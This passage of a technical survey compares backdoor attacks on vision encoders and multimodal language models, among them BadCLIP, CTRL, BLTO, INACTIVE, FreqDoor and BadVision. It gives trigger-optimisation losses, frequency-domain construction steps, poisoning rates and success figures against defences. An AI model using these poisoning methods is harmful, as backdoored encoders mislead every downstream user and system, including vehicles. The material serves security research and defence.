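The alignment term is BadEncoder's *L*₀, which draws triggered pictures towards the reference images. The disentangling term compares the triggered picture with an augmented copy of the original in hue, saturation and two measures of brightness, and falls as the two differ more. Zhang and colleagues chose colour because two of the most common augmentations, colour distortion and conversion to grey, mainly alter colour. The stealth term falls as the triggered picture becomes more similar to the original on four measures of image similarity. The disentangling term alone would favour glaring colours, which conflicts with the stealth term, and the weights *α* and *β* set the balance between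 them.

The attacker alternates between updating the generator with this loss and updating the encoder with BadEncoder's three loss terms, so the trigger and encoder adapt to each other. Zhang and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, using an encoder trained on STL10.

| Version of the attack | ASR, CIFAR10 | ASR, traffic signs | ASR, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
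| No disentangling term | 67.8% | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| No alignment term for the generator | 10.2% | 7.5% | 23.4% |
| Generator starts from random weights | 75.3% | 73.3% | 13.9% |

In the third row, the encoder still trains to link the trigger to the reference images, but the generator trains without them. The attack still collapses, so changing the encoder's weights apparently can't compensate for a faint trigger that was not optimised for the target. The last row shows how sensitive the search is to its starting point. The complete attack trains the generator alone, on stealth and disentangling, before changing the encoder.

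INACTIVE also worked on encoders trained with MoCo, BYOL, SimSiam and the clustering-based SwAV, with an ASR of at least 96.9% in all twelve tests. Its effect on accuracy in those tests is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a clean encoder. For example, the traffic sign classifier built on the SimSiam encoder got only 29.0% of clean pictures right, but there is no baseline for that figure. On OpenAI's CLIP, for which they do report a baseline, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.0% and the ASR was 99.95%.

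They also set INACTIVE's ASR of nearly 100% on CIFAR10 beside BLTO's 84.6% to 94.8%. As they acknowledge, the two attackers have different powers.

### An optimised patch for CLIP

An optimised trigger can also be a clearly visible patch. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from OpenAI's clean CLIP and search for a patch that already moves pictures towards the target class, bananas. The weights then need to change less to complete the backdoor, which should make it harder to detect and remove. Liu and Zhang use the same reasoning for their faint noise pattern.

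The search adjusts the patch's pixels to minimise

$$L=L_t+\lambda_1\max(0,\;L_p+\lambda_2L_n+\eta)$$

while CLIP's weights stay fixed. *L*ₜ is CLIP's own loss with the patched pictures paired with captions about bananas, so it falls as those pictures match banana captions better than other captions. *L*ₚ is the distance from a patched picture's embedding to that of a real banana photograph. *L*ₙ is minus the distance to the embedding of the same picture without the patch.

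Liang and colleagues set *λ*₂ and the margin *η* to 1. If a patched picture lies 0.4 from the bananas and 0.9 from its original, the bracketed term is 0.4 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.5, and the search keeps adjusting the patch to bring the picture closer to the bananas and further from its original. At distances of 0.2 and 1.3, the sum is −0.1, so the maximum is 0 and only the caption term still affects the patch.

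The finished patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the picture. Smaller patches did worse, and larger ones did no better. The attacker pastes the patch into the centre of 1,500 pictures and gives them banana captions, then mixes them into 500,000 captioned pictures and fine-tunes CLIP on the combined set. A third of the 1,500 are pictures that CLIP nearly classifies as bananas, a third are the least banana-like in the set they were drawn from, and the rest are random.

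Liang and colleagues compared the patch with other triggers, using the same number of poisoned pictures for each. CleanCLIP, in the last column, tries to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean captioned pictures.

| Trigger | ASR, zero-shot | ASR, linear classifier | ASR, zero-shot after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 96.3% | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| Translucent noise over the whole picture | 97.7% | 0.05% | 18.4% |
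| Patch optimised for one caption (TrojanVQA) | 98.2% | 0.01% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP's patch | 98.8% | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Optimising the trigger gains almost nothing in zero-shot use, because a patch of random noise already succeeds 96% of the time. But when a user trains a linear classifier on the embeddings, BadCLIP's optimised patch works as well as it did in zero-shot use, while the other triggers do no better than chance (0.1% with a thousand classes).

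Carlini and Terzis found a backdoor that worked in zero-shot use but not with a linear classifier, and did not explain why. *BadCLIP* suggests a reason. A zero-shot classifier compares a picture with captions, so the triggered picture only has to lie closer to the banana caption than to the others. A linear classifier learns from photographs of bananas, so the triggered picture has to lie among those. Only BadCLIP's search includes real banana photographs. TrojanVQA's patch is optimised for a caption, and it fails with a linear classifier. The comparison isn't quite fair, since TrojanVQA also relies on a trigger word in the text, which a linear classifier never receives. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the linear test with the caption term or the photograph term alone, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

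After the CleanCLIP defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 74.5% with the caption term alone, 65.2% with the photograph terms alone and 87.6% with both. Choosing the 1,500 pictures as described added another two percentage points.

Two attacks named BadCLIP were first posted in November 2023, one by Liang and colleagues and the other by Bai, Gao and colleagues. *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) plants the backdoor during prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a task by training a few extra inputs to the text encoder instead of fine-tuning the whole model. Its trigger affects both the image side and the text side.

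### How a trigger is made and what it looks like

"Optimised" describes how an attacker arrives at a trigger, while "patch" describes its form. The two labels can apply to the same trigger.

| | Patch | Change to the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | BadEncoder's white square, SSL-Backdoor's coloured squares | CTRL's frequency pattern, colour filters |
| Found by search | BadCLIP, TrojanVQA | BLTO, INACTIVE, BadVision |

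BadVision is Liu and Zhang's attack on the encoders of multimodal language models. Huang and colleagues re-tested it in 2026 alongside Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP. With no defence in place, BadVision's faint pattern had an attack success rate of 99.0% and BadCLIP's patch at least 99.6%, so the two optimised triggers worked about equally well despite looking so different. A defence that looks for a small, conspicuous area could find only BadCLIP's patch.

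The optimised patch in *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looks like a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. The attack succeeded in 65% of physical tests.

A faint optimised trigger can still be visible. Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge whether pictures carried a trigger. People were wrong 6.4% of the time with BadEncoder's white square, 25.0% with BLTO and 49.5% with INACTIVE, where guessing would give 50%. An attentive person can therefore usually spot BLTO's trigger despite its limit of 8 levels, at least in small pictures. Zhang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR10 imply that BLTO typically changes a colour value by about 8 levels, its full allowance, and INACTIVE by about 4. INACTIVE still shifts colours slightly in some pictures. People who aren't looking for a trigger would presumably miss more triggers.

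### What the search costs the attacker

Optimised triggers take more computation than a plain square, which can be pasted on a few hundred pictures in seconds. For BLTO, the attacker has to run contrastive training, with several restarts, before poisoning anything. BadCLIP's search needs less. The supplementary material to *BadCLIP* (2024) describes 50 passes over 10,000 pictures, followed by ten passes of fine-tuning over the 500,000 pairs. The search requires CLIP's weights, which OpenAI has published. If an encoder's weights aren't public, the attacker has to search on a similar model and hope the patch transfers.

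The choice of stand-in affects the result. On CIFAR10, Sun and colleagues trained BLTO's stand-in with three different methods and tested each version against victims trained with the same three methods.

| Stand-in's training | ASR, SimCLR victim | ASR, BYOL victim | ASR, SimSiam victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| SimCLR | 91.5% | 78.6% | 87.6% |
| BYOL | 72.0% | 76.4% | 74.1% |

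The best trigger doesn't always come from a stand-in encoder trained with the victim's method. Against a BYOL victim, a SimSiam stand-in beats a BYOL one by 18 points. All nine combinations of stand-in and victim still work most of the time, so a poor choice of stand-in leaves the attack weaker but usable.

Both attacks need pictures of the target class. BLTO used 500 for each CIFAR dataset and 1,300 for ImageNet-100, whereas BadEncoder needs one good reference image. The BadCLIP paper mentions 1,900 captioned pictures of bananas, but its supplement mentions 128, repeated to match the other data. Either number is easy to collect for bananas but would be harder to collect for a particular person's face or a rare disease.

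The triggers in BLTO and INACTIVE depend on the picture, so the attacker has to get the image file and run the generator on it before it reaches the victim's system. BadCLIP's patch is the same for every picture, so an attacker can print it.

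## Frequency-domain triggers

BLTO and INACTIVE train a network to generate their faint patterns. A frequency-domain trigger is also faint and covers the whole picture, but a few numbers can specify it. For CTRL, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, these are two frequencies and a strength. The attacker separates a picture's colours from its brightness, breaks the colours down into regular waves, strengthens two of the waves and puts the picture back together.

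### Brightness and colour channels

A simple formula converts a pixel's red, green and blue values (*R*, *G* and *B*) into a brightness *Y* and two colour values, *C*b and *C*r, which record how far blue and red differ from the brightness:

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B,\qquad C_b=128+0.564(B-Y),\qquad C_r=128+0.713(R-Y)$$

A grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so both its colour values are 128. The pixel (120, 200, 64) has a brightness of 160.6 and colour values of 73.5 and 99.1. If an attacker adds 3 to each colour value and converts back, the pixel becomes (124, 197, 69), but its brightness is still 160.6.

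People notice small changes in brightness more easily than in colour, so Li and colleagues put their trigger only in the two colour channels.

### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of waves. Component 0 is constant, and component *k* is a wave that completes *k* half-cycles along the row. Low-numbered components describe smooth areas, and high-numbered ones describe edges and fine texture.

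In a row of four pixels that all have the value 100, component 0 is 200 and the other three are 0. If an attacker raises only component 2, from 0 to 10, and transforms back, all four pixels change, to 105, 95, 95 and 105.

A picture needs waves in two directions. Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, give the formulas, which for a square channel of *N* by *N* pixels are

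$$F(u,v)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}f(i,j)\,G(i,j,u,v),\qquad f(i,j)=\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1}F(u,v)\,G(i,j,u,v)$$

$$G(i,j,u,v)=c(u)\,c(v)\cos\frac{\pi(i+0.5)u}{N}\cos\frac{\pi(j+0.5)v}{N}$$

Here *f*(*i*, *j*) is the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, and *F*(*u*, *v*) is the strength of the wave pattern with *u* half-cycles down the image and *v* across it. *c*(0) is √(1/*N*), and *c*(*k*) is √(2/*N*) for *k* > 0.

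These factors make the transform orthonormal, which means that the squared values of each wave pattern add up to 1, and the pixel-by-pixel products of any two different patterns add up to 0. Adding 50 to one component therefore adds 50 times that component's pattern to the picture and leaves the other components unchanged.

### How CTRL builds its trigger

The attacker takes a picture of the target class, converts it to brightness and colour channels, and applies the DCT to both colour channels. The attacker then adds 50 to the components at frequencies 15 and 31 in each, reverses the DCT, and converts the image back to RGB. The two frequencies presumably refer to the components (15, 15) and (31, 31), as in the earlier attack that CTRL's trigger comes from.

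In a 32 by 32 picture, *c*(15) is √(2/32), or 0.25, so no value of the wave pattern exceeds 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Adding 50 to the component changes any pixel of that channel by at most 50 × 0.0625, about 3.1 levels out of 255. The typical change (the root mean square) is about 1.6 levels, because the squared changes add up to 50², or 2,500, over 1,024 pixels, an average of 2.44.

With both components, the trigger typically changes a colour channel by 2.2 levels. Converting back to red, green and blue increases this to about 3.2 levels, less than half of BLTO's typical change.

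The attacker adds the same numbers to every picture, so the pattern is the same on each one, apart from rounding and pixels already at 0 or 255.

Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images, using a trigger strength of 50 for those images and 100 for the test images. They measured the following attack success rates (ASR).

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
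| CIFAR100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100, at 64 by 64 pixels | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

CTRL had a higher attack success rate than SSL-Backdoor's patch in all nine cases, though its rate on ImageNet-100 was below 50%. Clean accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of a clean encoder's.

The results also depend on the network and the poisoning rate. On CIFAR10 with SimCLR, the ASR was 79.8% for MobileNet-V2 and 38.3% for ShuffleNet-V2, two small networks designed for phones. Li and colleagues conclude that CTRL is insensitive to the choice of encoder, but the ShuffleNet-V2 result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Halving the poisoning rate to 0.5% reduced the ASR on a ResNet-18 to about 50%.

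### Earlier attacks on labelled training

CTRL combines two ideas from attacks on classifiers trained with labels. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, altered only images of the target class and left their labels correct, so that a check of the data would find no mislabelled images. Their trigger for traffic signs was a sine wave across the whole image. Attacks on contrastive training work in the same way.

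The trigger comes from the FTrojan attack. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) raised the frequency components (15, 15) and (31, 31) in the colour channels by 30 to 50. They divided larger pictures into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and added the pattern to each block. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned and relabelled, the ASR averaged 98.8% over five datasets. On CIFAR10 they also tested a version that left the labels correct, as Barni and colleagues had. It reached 97.7% after they distorted the poisoned pictures to make them harder to recognise.

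FTrojan's results give mixed support for using the colour channels. On CIFAR10, the paper's signal-to-noise ratios imply a typical change of 2.3 levels with the trigger in the colour channels, 3.8 with brightness included, and only 1.3 when Wang and colleagues put it directly into red, green and blue. The remaining arguments for the colour channels are how people perceive colour and a slightly higher ASR, 99.97% against 95.99%.

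Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the trigger on real objects by printing the pattern on a nearly transparent film. For this to work, a camera would have to pick up differences of a few levels between neighbouring pixels, which seems difficult.

Other attackers search for the best frequencies for the trigger. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) train a clean network, perturb its test images at one frequency at a time and count the resulting errors. They then place the trigger at the frequencies that cause the most errors. On ImageNet, with 1% of the images poisoned, this gave an ASR of 87.7%, compared with 54 to 57% for random frequencies and at most 23% for the least sensitive ones. Such a trigger belongs to both the optimised and frequency-domain families.

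A trigger that people can't see in an image may still be obvious in the image's frequency components. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) criticises FTrojan for this, and *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for a trigger while limiting how much the components change.

### What the augmentations leave of the pattern

Unlike a corner patch, CTRL's pattern covers the whole picture, so every crop contains some of it. Component 15 completes a wave about every 4.3 pixels, so any 16 by 16 crop contains nearly four waves in each direction. Component 31 changes sign at almost every pixel, which gives a fine chequerboard.

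Training alters the pattern, however, because enlarging each crop to full size stretches the waves. Li and colleagues used crops covering between 20% and 100% of the picture's area, so a wave of 4.3 pixels could stretch to about 9.5. The encoder has to recognise the pattern at all these scales. A horizontal flip does less harm, since it only swaps the peaks and troughs.

Converting a copy to greyscale removes the trigger, because the trigger changes only colour, not brightness. Li and colleagues' set-up converts each copy with a probability of 20%, so both copies of a picture keep their colours only 64% of the time.

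The claim that the trigger resists augmentation seems fair for cropping. It is less true for colour changes, which overlap with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues blame this kind of overlap for the failure of other faint triggers.

### A stronger trigger at test time

The attacker can use a weaker trigger in the poisoned training images than in the images the victim's system will classify. A weak trigger suits the training data because somebody may inspect the images, and because too strong a trigger loses its link to the target class. At test time the attacker needs to get only one image past the system, so the trigger can be stronger.

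Li and colleagues kept the trigger strength at 50 during training and raised it from 50 to 250 at test time. On CIFAR10 with SimCLR, the attack success rate rose from 36% to 99%. Raising the test strength can't lower clean accuracy, because the encoder is already trained.

The table shows these results alongside the size of the change, calculated for two components in each colour channel. The value for a strength of 100 comes from the main experiment.

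| Strength at test time | Typical change, colour channels | Typical change, red, green and blue | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 levels | 3.2 levels | 36% |
| 100 | 4.4 levels | 6.4 levels | 85.3% |
| 250 | 11.0 levels | 15.9 levels | 99% |

An ASR of 99% therefore requires a pattern five times as strong as the one in the training data, and about twice as strong as BLTO's. Li and colleagues call the poisoned pictures indistinguishable from clean ones, but that is weak evidence of how these test pictures look.

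The 36% is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues measured 67.3% in a separate test with the same trigger strength, also on CIFAR10 with SimCLR. They don't discuss the difference.

Because the training pattern is weak, a defender may be able to disrupt it with random noise. When Li and colleagues added noise of up to 16 levels to the training data, the ASR remained high. At 25 levels, the ASR fell to 16% and accuracy dropped by 2.1 points. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's strength would have to guess how much noise to add.

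### Low and high frequencies

Li and colleagues expect lower frequencies and larger changes to make the attack more effective but easier to see. Their tests of strength support this for larger changes, but they offer only an intuition for frequency. Wang and colleagues' FTrojan results on labelled training suggest the opposite for frequency. At a constant strength, the ASR on CIFAR10 was 70.9% for component (4, 4), 13.7% for (8, 8), 90.4% for (12, 12) and 99.9% for (28, 28).

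A likely reason is that natural pictures have most of their content in the low frequencies. An extra 30 there is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between pictures, but it stands out at (28, 28).

Low-frequency triggers have an advantage when something removes fine detail before the image reaches the network. Yue and colleagues compared three triggers on a supervised CIFAR10 classifier. They adjusted the strengths so that each trigger worked reasonably well without blur, then blurred the test images.

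| Components | Typical change | ASR | ASR after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (28, 0), (30, 0), (31, 0) | 7.0 levels | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| (1, 10), (1, 9), (0, 10) | 15.9 levels | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| (1, 7), (3, 6), (5, 3) | 21.3 levels | 88.2% | 84.7% |

The high-frequency trigger was the most effective and least visible, but blurring destroyed it. The other two survived blurring but needed changes two to three times as large. Low frequencies therefore make the attack more robust but also more visible, although the network doesn't learn them more easily. The blur in this test was too strong for practical use, since it also cut clean accuracy from about 91% to 57%.

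Yue and colleagues chose the trigger in the middle row for their attack. They look for frequencies that filters barely affect and whose strength varies a lot between pictures. They then set each chosen component to a fixed value, whereas CTRL adds a fixed amount. If the target value is 70, a picture with 20 at that frequency gets 50 more and a picture with 60 gets 10 more. The added pattern therefore differs from picture to picture, which makes it harder to reconstruct. They also change the brightness, which CTRL does not. On CIFAR10, their attack's ASR was 92.1% with SimCLR and 91.6% with MoCo v2.

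### Blur during training

Blur is CTRL's main weakness. Li and colleagues trained their encoders with cropping, flipping, colour distortion and greyscale conversion, but without the blur that SimCLR originally used. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* tested CTRL against a victim who adds blur, using SimSiam on ImageNet-100 with "nautilus" as the target class.

| Attack | ASR without blur | ASR with blur | Clean accuracy without blur | Clean accuracy with blur |
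|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 35.62% | 1.04% | 73.68% | 71.04% |
| BLTO | 98.58% | 99.13% | 74.01% | 72.98% |

Blur removed CTRL's backdoor completely and reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 points. BLTO's trigger was optimised to withstand blur, because the attacker's simulation of contrastive training already included it.

The arithmetic of blurring shows why CTRL's frequencies are a poor choice here. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the standard deviation *σ* of the weights, in pixels, sets its width. It multiplies the wave pattern (*u*, *v*) by approximately

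$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\pi^2(u^2+v^2)}{2N^2}\right)$$

For *N* = 32, a blur of one pixel multiplies component (15, 15) by 0.11, so an added 50 shrinks to less than 6. It multiplies (31, 31) by about 0.0001, which virtually erases the chequerboard. Yue and colleagues' component (1, 10) keeps 61% of its strength.

Blur weakens CTRL's pattern less than this in real training, which crops and enlarges the picture before blurring it. If the crop is half as wide as the picture, the waves of (15, 15) become twice as long and keep 58% of their strength. Some copies therefore still show the pattern, which may be why blur did not quite reduce CTRL to chance level in Chen and colleagues' re-test on CIFAR10.

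Blurring images during training doesn't seem to stop every frequency-domain trigger. MoCo v2 normally uses blur, and Yue and colleagues kept its default augmentations when they measured their 91.6%.

### Why laboratories disagree about CTRL

Li and colleagues measured a far higher attack success rate (ASR) for CTRL on CIFAR10 with SimCLR than Sun and colleagues did. Both groups poisoned 1% of the images and used the same four kinds of augmentation, without blur, but other settings differed.

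| | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 85.3% | 32.18% |
| Clean accuracy | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Training | 500 epochs | 800 epochs |
| Temperature *τ* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Target class | Class 0 (aeroplanes), in at least one test | Trucks |
| User's classifier | Small network, 50 labelled pictures per class | Nearest neighbours among the labelled training pictures |

Sun and colleagues' explanation, that their encoder is more accurate, doesn't fit their other results. On ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, their encoder was also more accurate than Li and colleagues' (71.1% against 42.2%), yet they measured a higher ASR for CTRL (46.6% against 20.4%). With BYOL on CIFAR100, they measured an ASR of 85.7%, about double Li and colleagues' figure.

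Training length is also an unlikely cause. In another test, Li and colleagues trained SimCLR for between 600 and 1,000 epochs, and the ASR stayed above 75%. They also found that more labelled pictures raise the ASR, so the user's classifier should have pushed the result in the opposite direction.

Temperature is a better candidate, because a low temperature makes SimCLR push similar pictures apart more strongly, which could scatter the triggered ones. BLTO's own ASR seems to have risen from 91.3% at a temperature of 0.2 to 95.5% at 0.5, judging by apparently mislabelled figures in the paper's appendix. But BYOL and SimSiam have no temperature setting, and CTRL did much worse with them too, at 23.9% against 61.9% with BYOL and 34.8% against 74.9% with SimSiam.

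The remaining factors are the target class and which pictures the attacker poisons. SSL-Backdoor's results varied more than tenfold between target classes. When Li and colleagues varied how they chose the pictures, using SimCLR on CIFAR10, a random choice gave 85.3%, pictures near the centre of the class gave 57.1%, and a selection spread evenly over the class gave 31.2%. Sun and colleagues also chose at random, but a different random draw might change the results considerably.

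The example command in Li, Pang and colleagues' published code uses different training settings from those in their paper. It trains for 800 epochs at a learning rate of 0.06, while the paper lists 500 epochs and a rate of 0.5 for SimCLR.

The re-tests by Chen and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues gave results closer to the original figure, so CTRL evidently can work well on CIFAR10 without blur. Each of these comparisons changes several settings at once, so the reason for the low result remains unknown.

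### FreqDoor

Researchers have since applied frequency-domain triggers to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, September 2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes such a model and then distributes it. The attacker trains only the connector, a small module that passes the image encoder's output to the language model. The encoder stays frozen and contains no backdoor, so checking it alone would reveal nothing wrong. The attack works because a clean encoder still passes on enough of the trigger pattern for the connector to learn it.

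FreqDoor uses the Fourier transform, a relative of the DCT that gives each wave an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases largely determine where things are in a picture, so the attacker leaves them alone. Within a chosen band of frequencies, the attacker mixes in amplitudes from another picture:

$$\tilde A=(1-\alpha)A_{\text{clean}}+\alpha A_{\text{source}}$$

With the default *α* of 0.15, a wave with amplitude 200 in the clean picture and 1,000 in the other has a new amplitude of 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 1,000 = 320. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a mix of 60% clean and 40% poisoned pictures, whereas attacks on pre-training data poison 1% or less. The model learns to insert the attacker's text into an otherwise normal answer when given a poisoned picture.

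| Model | ASR, captions (Flickr8k) | ASR, captions (COCO) | ASR, questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% |

As with CTRL, a stronger attack is more visible. In a test on BLIP-2, raising *α* from 0.05 to 0.15 and then 0.25 increased the ASR from 24.4% to 89.6% and then 99.2%, and the typical change to a pixel from 5.7 to 10.4 and then 15.9 levels.

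Prodhan and colleagues also limited the test-time trigger to one frequency band at a time. On BLIP-2, the low band alone gave an ASR of 56.0%, while the middle and high bands each gave less than 1%. They conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies. However, the low band also changed the images about seven times as much as the others, because images have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, so the test doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of trigger strength.

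Blurring the test pictures cut the ASR on Flickr8k to 8.5% for LLaVA and 61.5% for BLIP-2, but InstructBLIP still inserted the attacker's text 75.9% of the time. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, left the ASR between 53% and 64%. Compression cut the ASR of Hammoud and Ghanem's own trigger to near zero until they also trained the backdoor on compressed pictures. After that, the ASR stayed above 80% even under compression strong enough to lower the classifier's accuracy by 10 points.

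## What users of a backdoored encoder inherit

A backdoored encoder keeps its backdoor when it is used frozen or zero-shot, because neither use changes the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, with effects that range from erasing the backdoor to activating a dormant one.

### Frozen encoders and zero-shot classifiers

Correct labels don't protect a user who trains a classifier on a frozen backdoored encoder, because the encoder already gives triggered images features similar to those of the target class. The better the classifier recognises that class, the more reliably it should mislabel triggered images. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that their backdoor became more effective when the user had more labels.

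Jia and colleagues tested BadEncoder on two publicly released encoders, Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP. They used 1% of ImageNet's training images as the shadow dataset for Google's encoder. They had no access to CLIP's 400 million training images, so they used CIFAR10's 50,000 small images instead.

| Encoder and use | Task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder |
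|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 76.5% | 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
| | STL10 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 10.2% | 100.0% |
| | SVHN | 72.6% | 73.8% | 32.3% | 99.9% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.4% | 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| | STL10 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| | SVHN | 70.6% | 70.3% | 20.8% | 100.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
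| | STL10 | 94.6% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| | SVHN | 11.7% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 100.0% |

With trained classifiers, clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 points on any task, so these users would have had no reason to suspect the encoder.

Zero-shot classification involves no training that could disturb the backdoor, but only the STL10 result resembles a realistic use. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on house numbers was close to chance, and the clean encoder already put more than half of the triggered pictures in the target class. STL10 also had the largest loss of accuracy, 1.8 points. This may be because a trained classifier can adapt to slightly shifted embeddings, whereas the vectors for the class descriptions stay fixed.

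One encoder can also pass different backdoors to different users. Jia and colleagues tested an encoder with three triggers, each for a different task. Clean accuracy rose on traffic signs and house numbers and fell by only 0.4 points on STL10. Three users could therefore each inherit a backdoor meant for their task without noticing a problem.

### What the attacker has to guess

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to guess what kind of pictures the user will classify and which classes the user will distinguish. The attacker can make several guesses by planting several backdoors at once.

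A backdoor can still cause errors when the attacker guesses the user's classes wrong. Suppose the attacker's target class was trucks, and a triggered picture of a dog has the embedding (0.98, 0.2). A user's zero-shot classifier has no class for trucks, only buses at (0.9, 0.44), cats at (0, 1) and fish at (−0.6, 0.8). The triggered dog has a similarity of 0.97 to buses, 0.2 to cats and −0.43 to fish, so the classifier labels it a bus. If the user sorts food instead, no class is close to trucks. Triggered pictures would probably still have embeddings close to each other and get similar labels, but the attacker couldn't easily predict which labels.

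Li and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in their paper on CTRL. They trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR100 pictures and used it to build a classifier for CIFAR10, whose classes are different. The classifier got 55.7% of clean pictures right but only 20.5% of pictures with the trigger. Its accuracy therefore fell most of the way to the roughly 10% it would have scored by giving every triggered picture the same label. Both figures come from the backdoored encoder, so part of the drop may be ordinary damage from the trigger pattern, which would also affect a clean encoder.

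Li and colleagues also report how triggered images were misclassified when the user's task lacked the target class. When the target was "truck" in the encoder's training data, these images tended to be classified as buses, pickup trucks or trains. This would be enough for an attacker who only wants the system to make mistakes, but not for one who wants a precise label.

### Multimodal language models

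An attacker who targets a multimodal language model doesn't have to guess the user's classes, because the model describes images in free text. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes a common design in which a small connector passes a pre-trained encoder's output to the language model. According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), one of the main current uses of encoders trained with text is as the frozen visual part of such a system.

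BadVision, the attack by Liu and Zhang, alters only the encoder. Its target is an image instead of a class, and any image with the trigger should give the language model nearly the same input as the target image. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and on MiniGPT-4, which uses EVA. The developers of both models kept the encoder frozen throughout training, so the standard training process would not have disturbed a backdoor.

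For LLaVA, the target was a painting of a smiling woman. With the trigger present, the model described such a painting, possibly the Mona Lisa, whether the picture showed a bus, a boat or an aeroplane. The table shows how the backdoor affected LLaVA's scores on standard tests. Caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people. For object checks, where the model must say whether a given object is in the picture, the score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects present that the model finds.

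| Test | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder, no trigger | Backdoored encoder, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 |
| Questions, GQA | 62.3% | 61.7% | 34.4% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% |
| Object checks, POPE (random version) | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 |

On images without the trigger, the tampered encoder's caption scores were about 5 points lower than the original's. A developer who had both encoders might notice the drop, but few users of a tampered encoder have the original.

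LLaVA's question-answering scores of about 35% overstate how much information it still got from triggered pictures. More than a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and it got 54% of those right, which is close to chance. It got 14.7% of the open-ended questions right. The object-check score is probably so low because the model answered "no" to nearly everything, as the painting contains few of the objects it was asked about.

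The wrong answers can stay consistent over a whole conversation. In one illustration, Liu and Zhang asked LLaVA about a street scene with cars waiting at a red light. The model advised slowing down when it used a clean encoder, but with the backdoored encoder and the trigger, it described a clear, tree-lined road and advised keeping up speed. This is a single example that was not tested on a vehicle, and the attacker would have to add a faint noise pattern to the image file. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that changes to pictures as they spread on the internet may destroy the trigger.

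Because the backdoor is in the encoder, it can still work when the encoder is attached to a different language model. Liu and Zhang attached the same encoder, without further training, to a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and measured an ASR of 100%. ImgTrojan, an earlier attack, alters the connector and the language model instead, so the attacker had to repeat it for the larger model, where its ASR was 65.7%. FreqDoor also plants its backdoor in the connector, so replacing the encoder with a clean one would address the cause for BadVision but not for FreqDoor.

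A backdoor from poisoned training data may give the attacker less control over what a language model describes. Liu and Zhang tried two such attacks, one by Carlini and Terzis and one by Liang and colleagues, on two CLIP encoders. The average similarity between triggered pictures and one chosen target picture rose by at most about 0.03, and by about 0.01 or less in most cases. That rules out close imitation of the target picture, but the test doesn't show whether a language model would still name the wrong object.

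Robots and vehicles can also use shared encoders. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) survey risks to these machines and warn that weaknesses in common encoders such as CLIP spread to every system built on them. An error in perception can then lead to a bad plan and a dangerous movement.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

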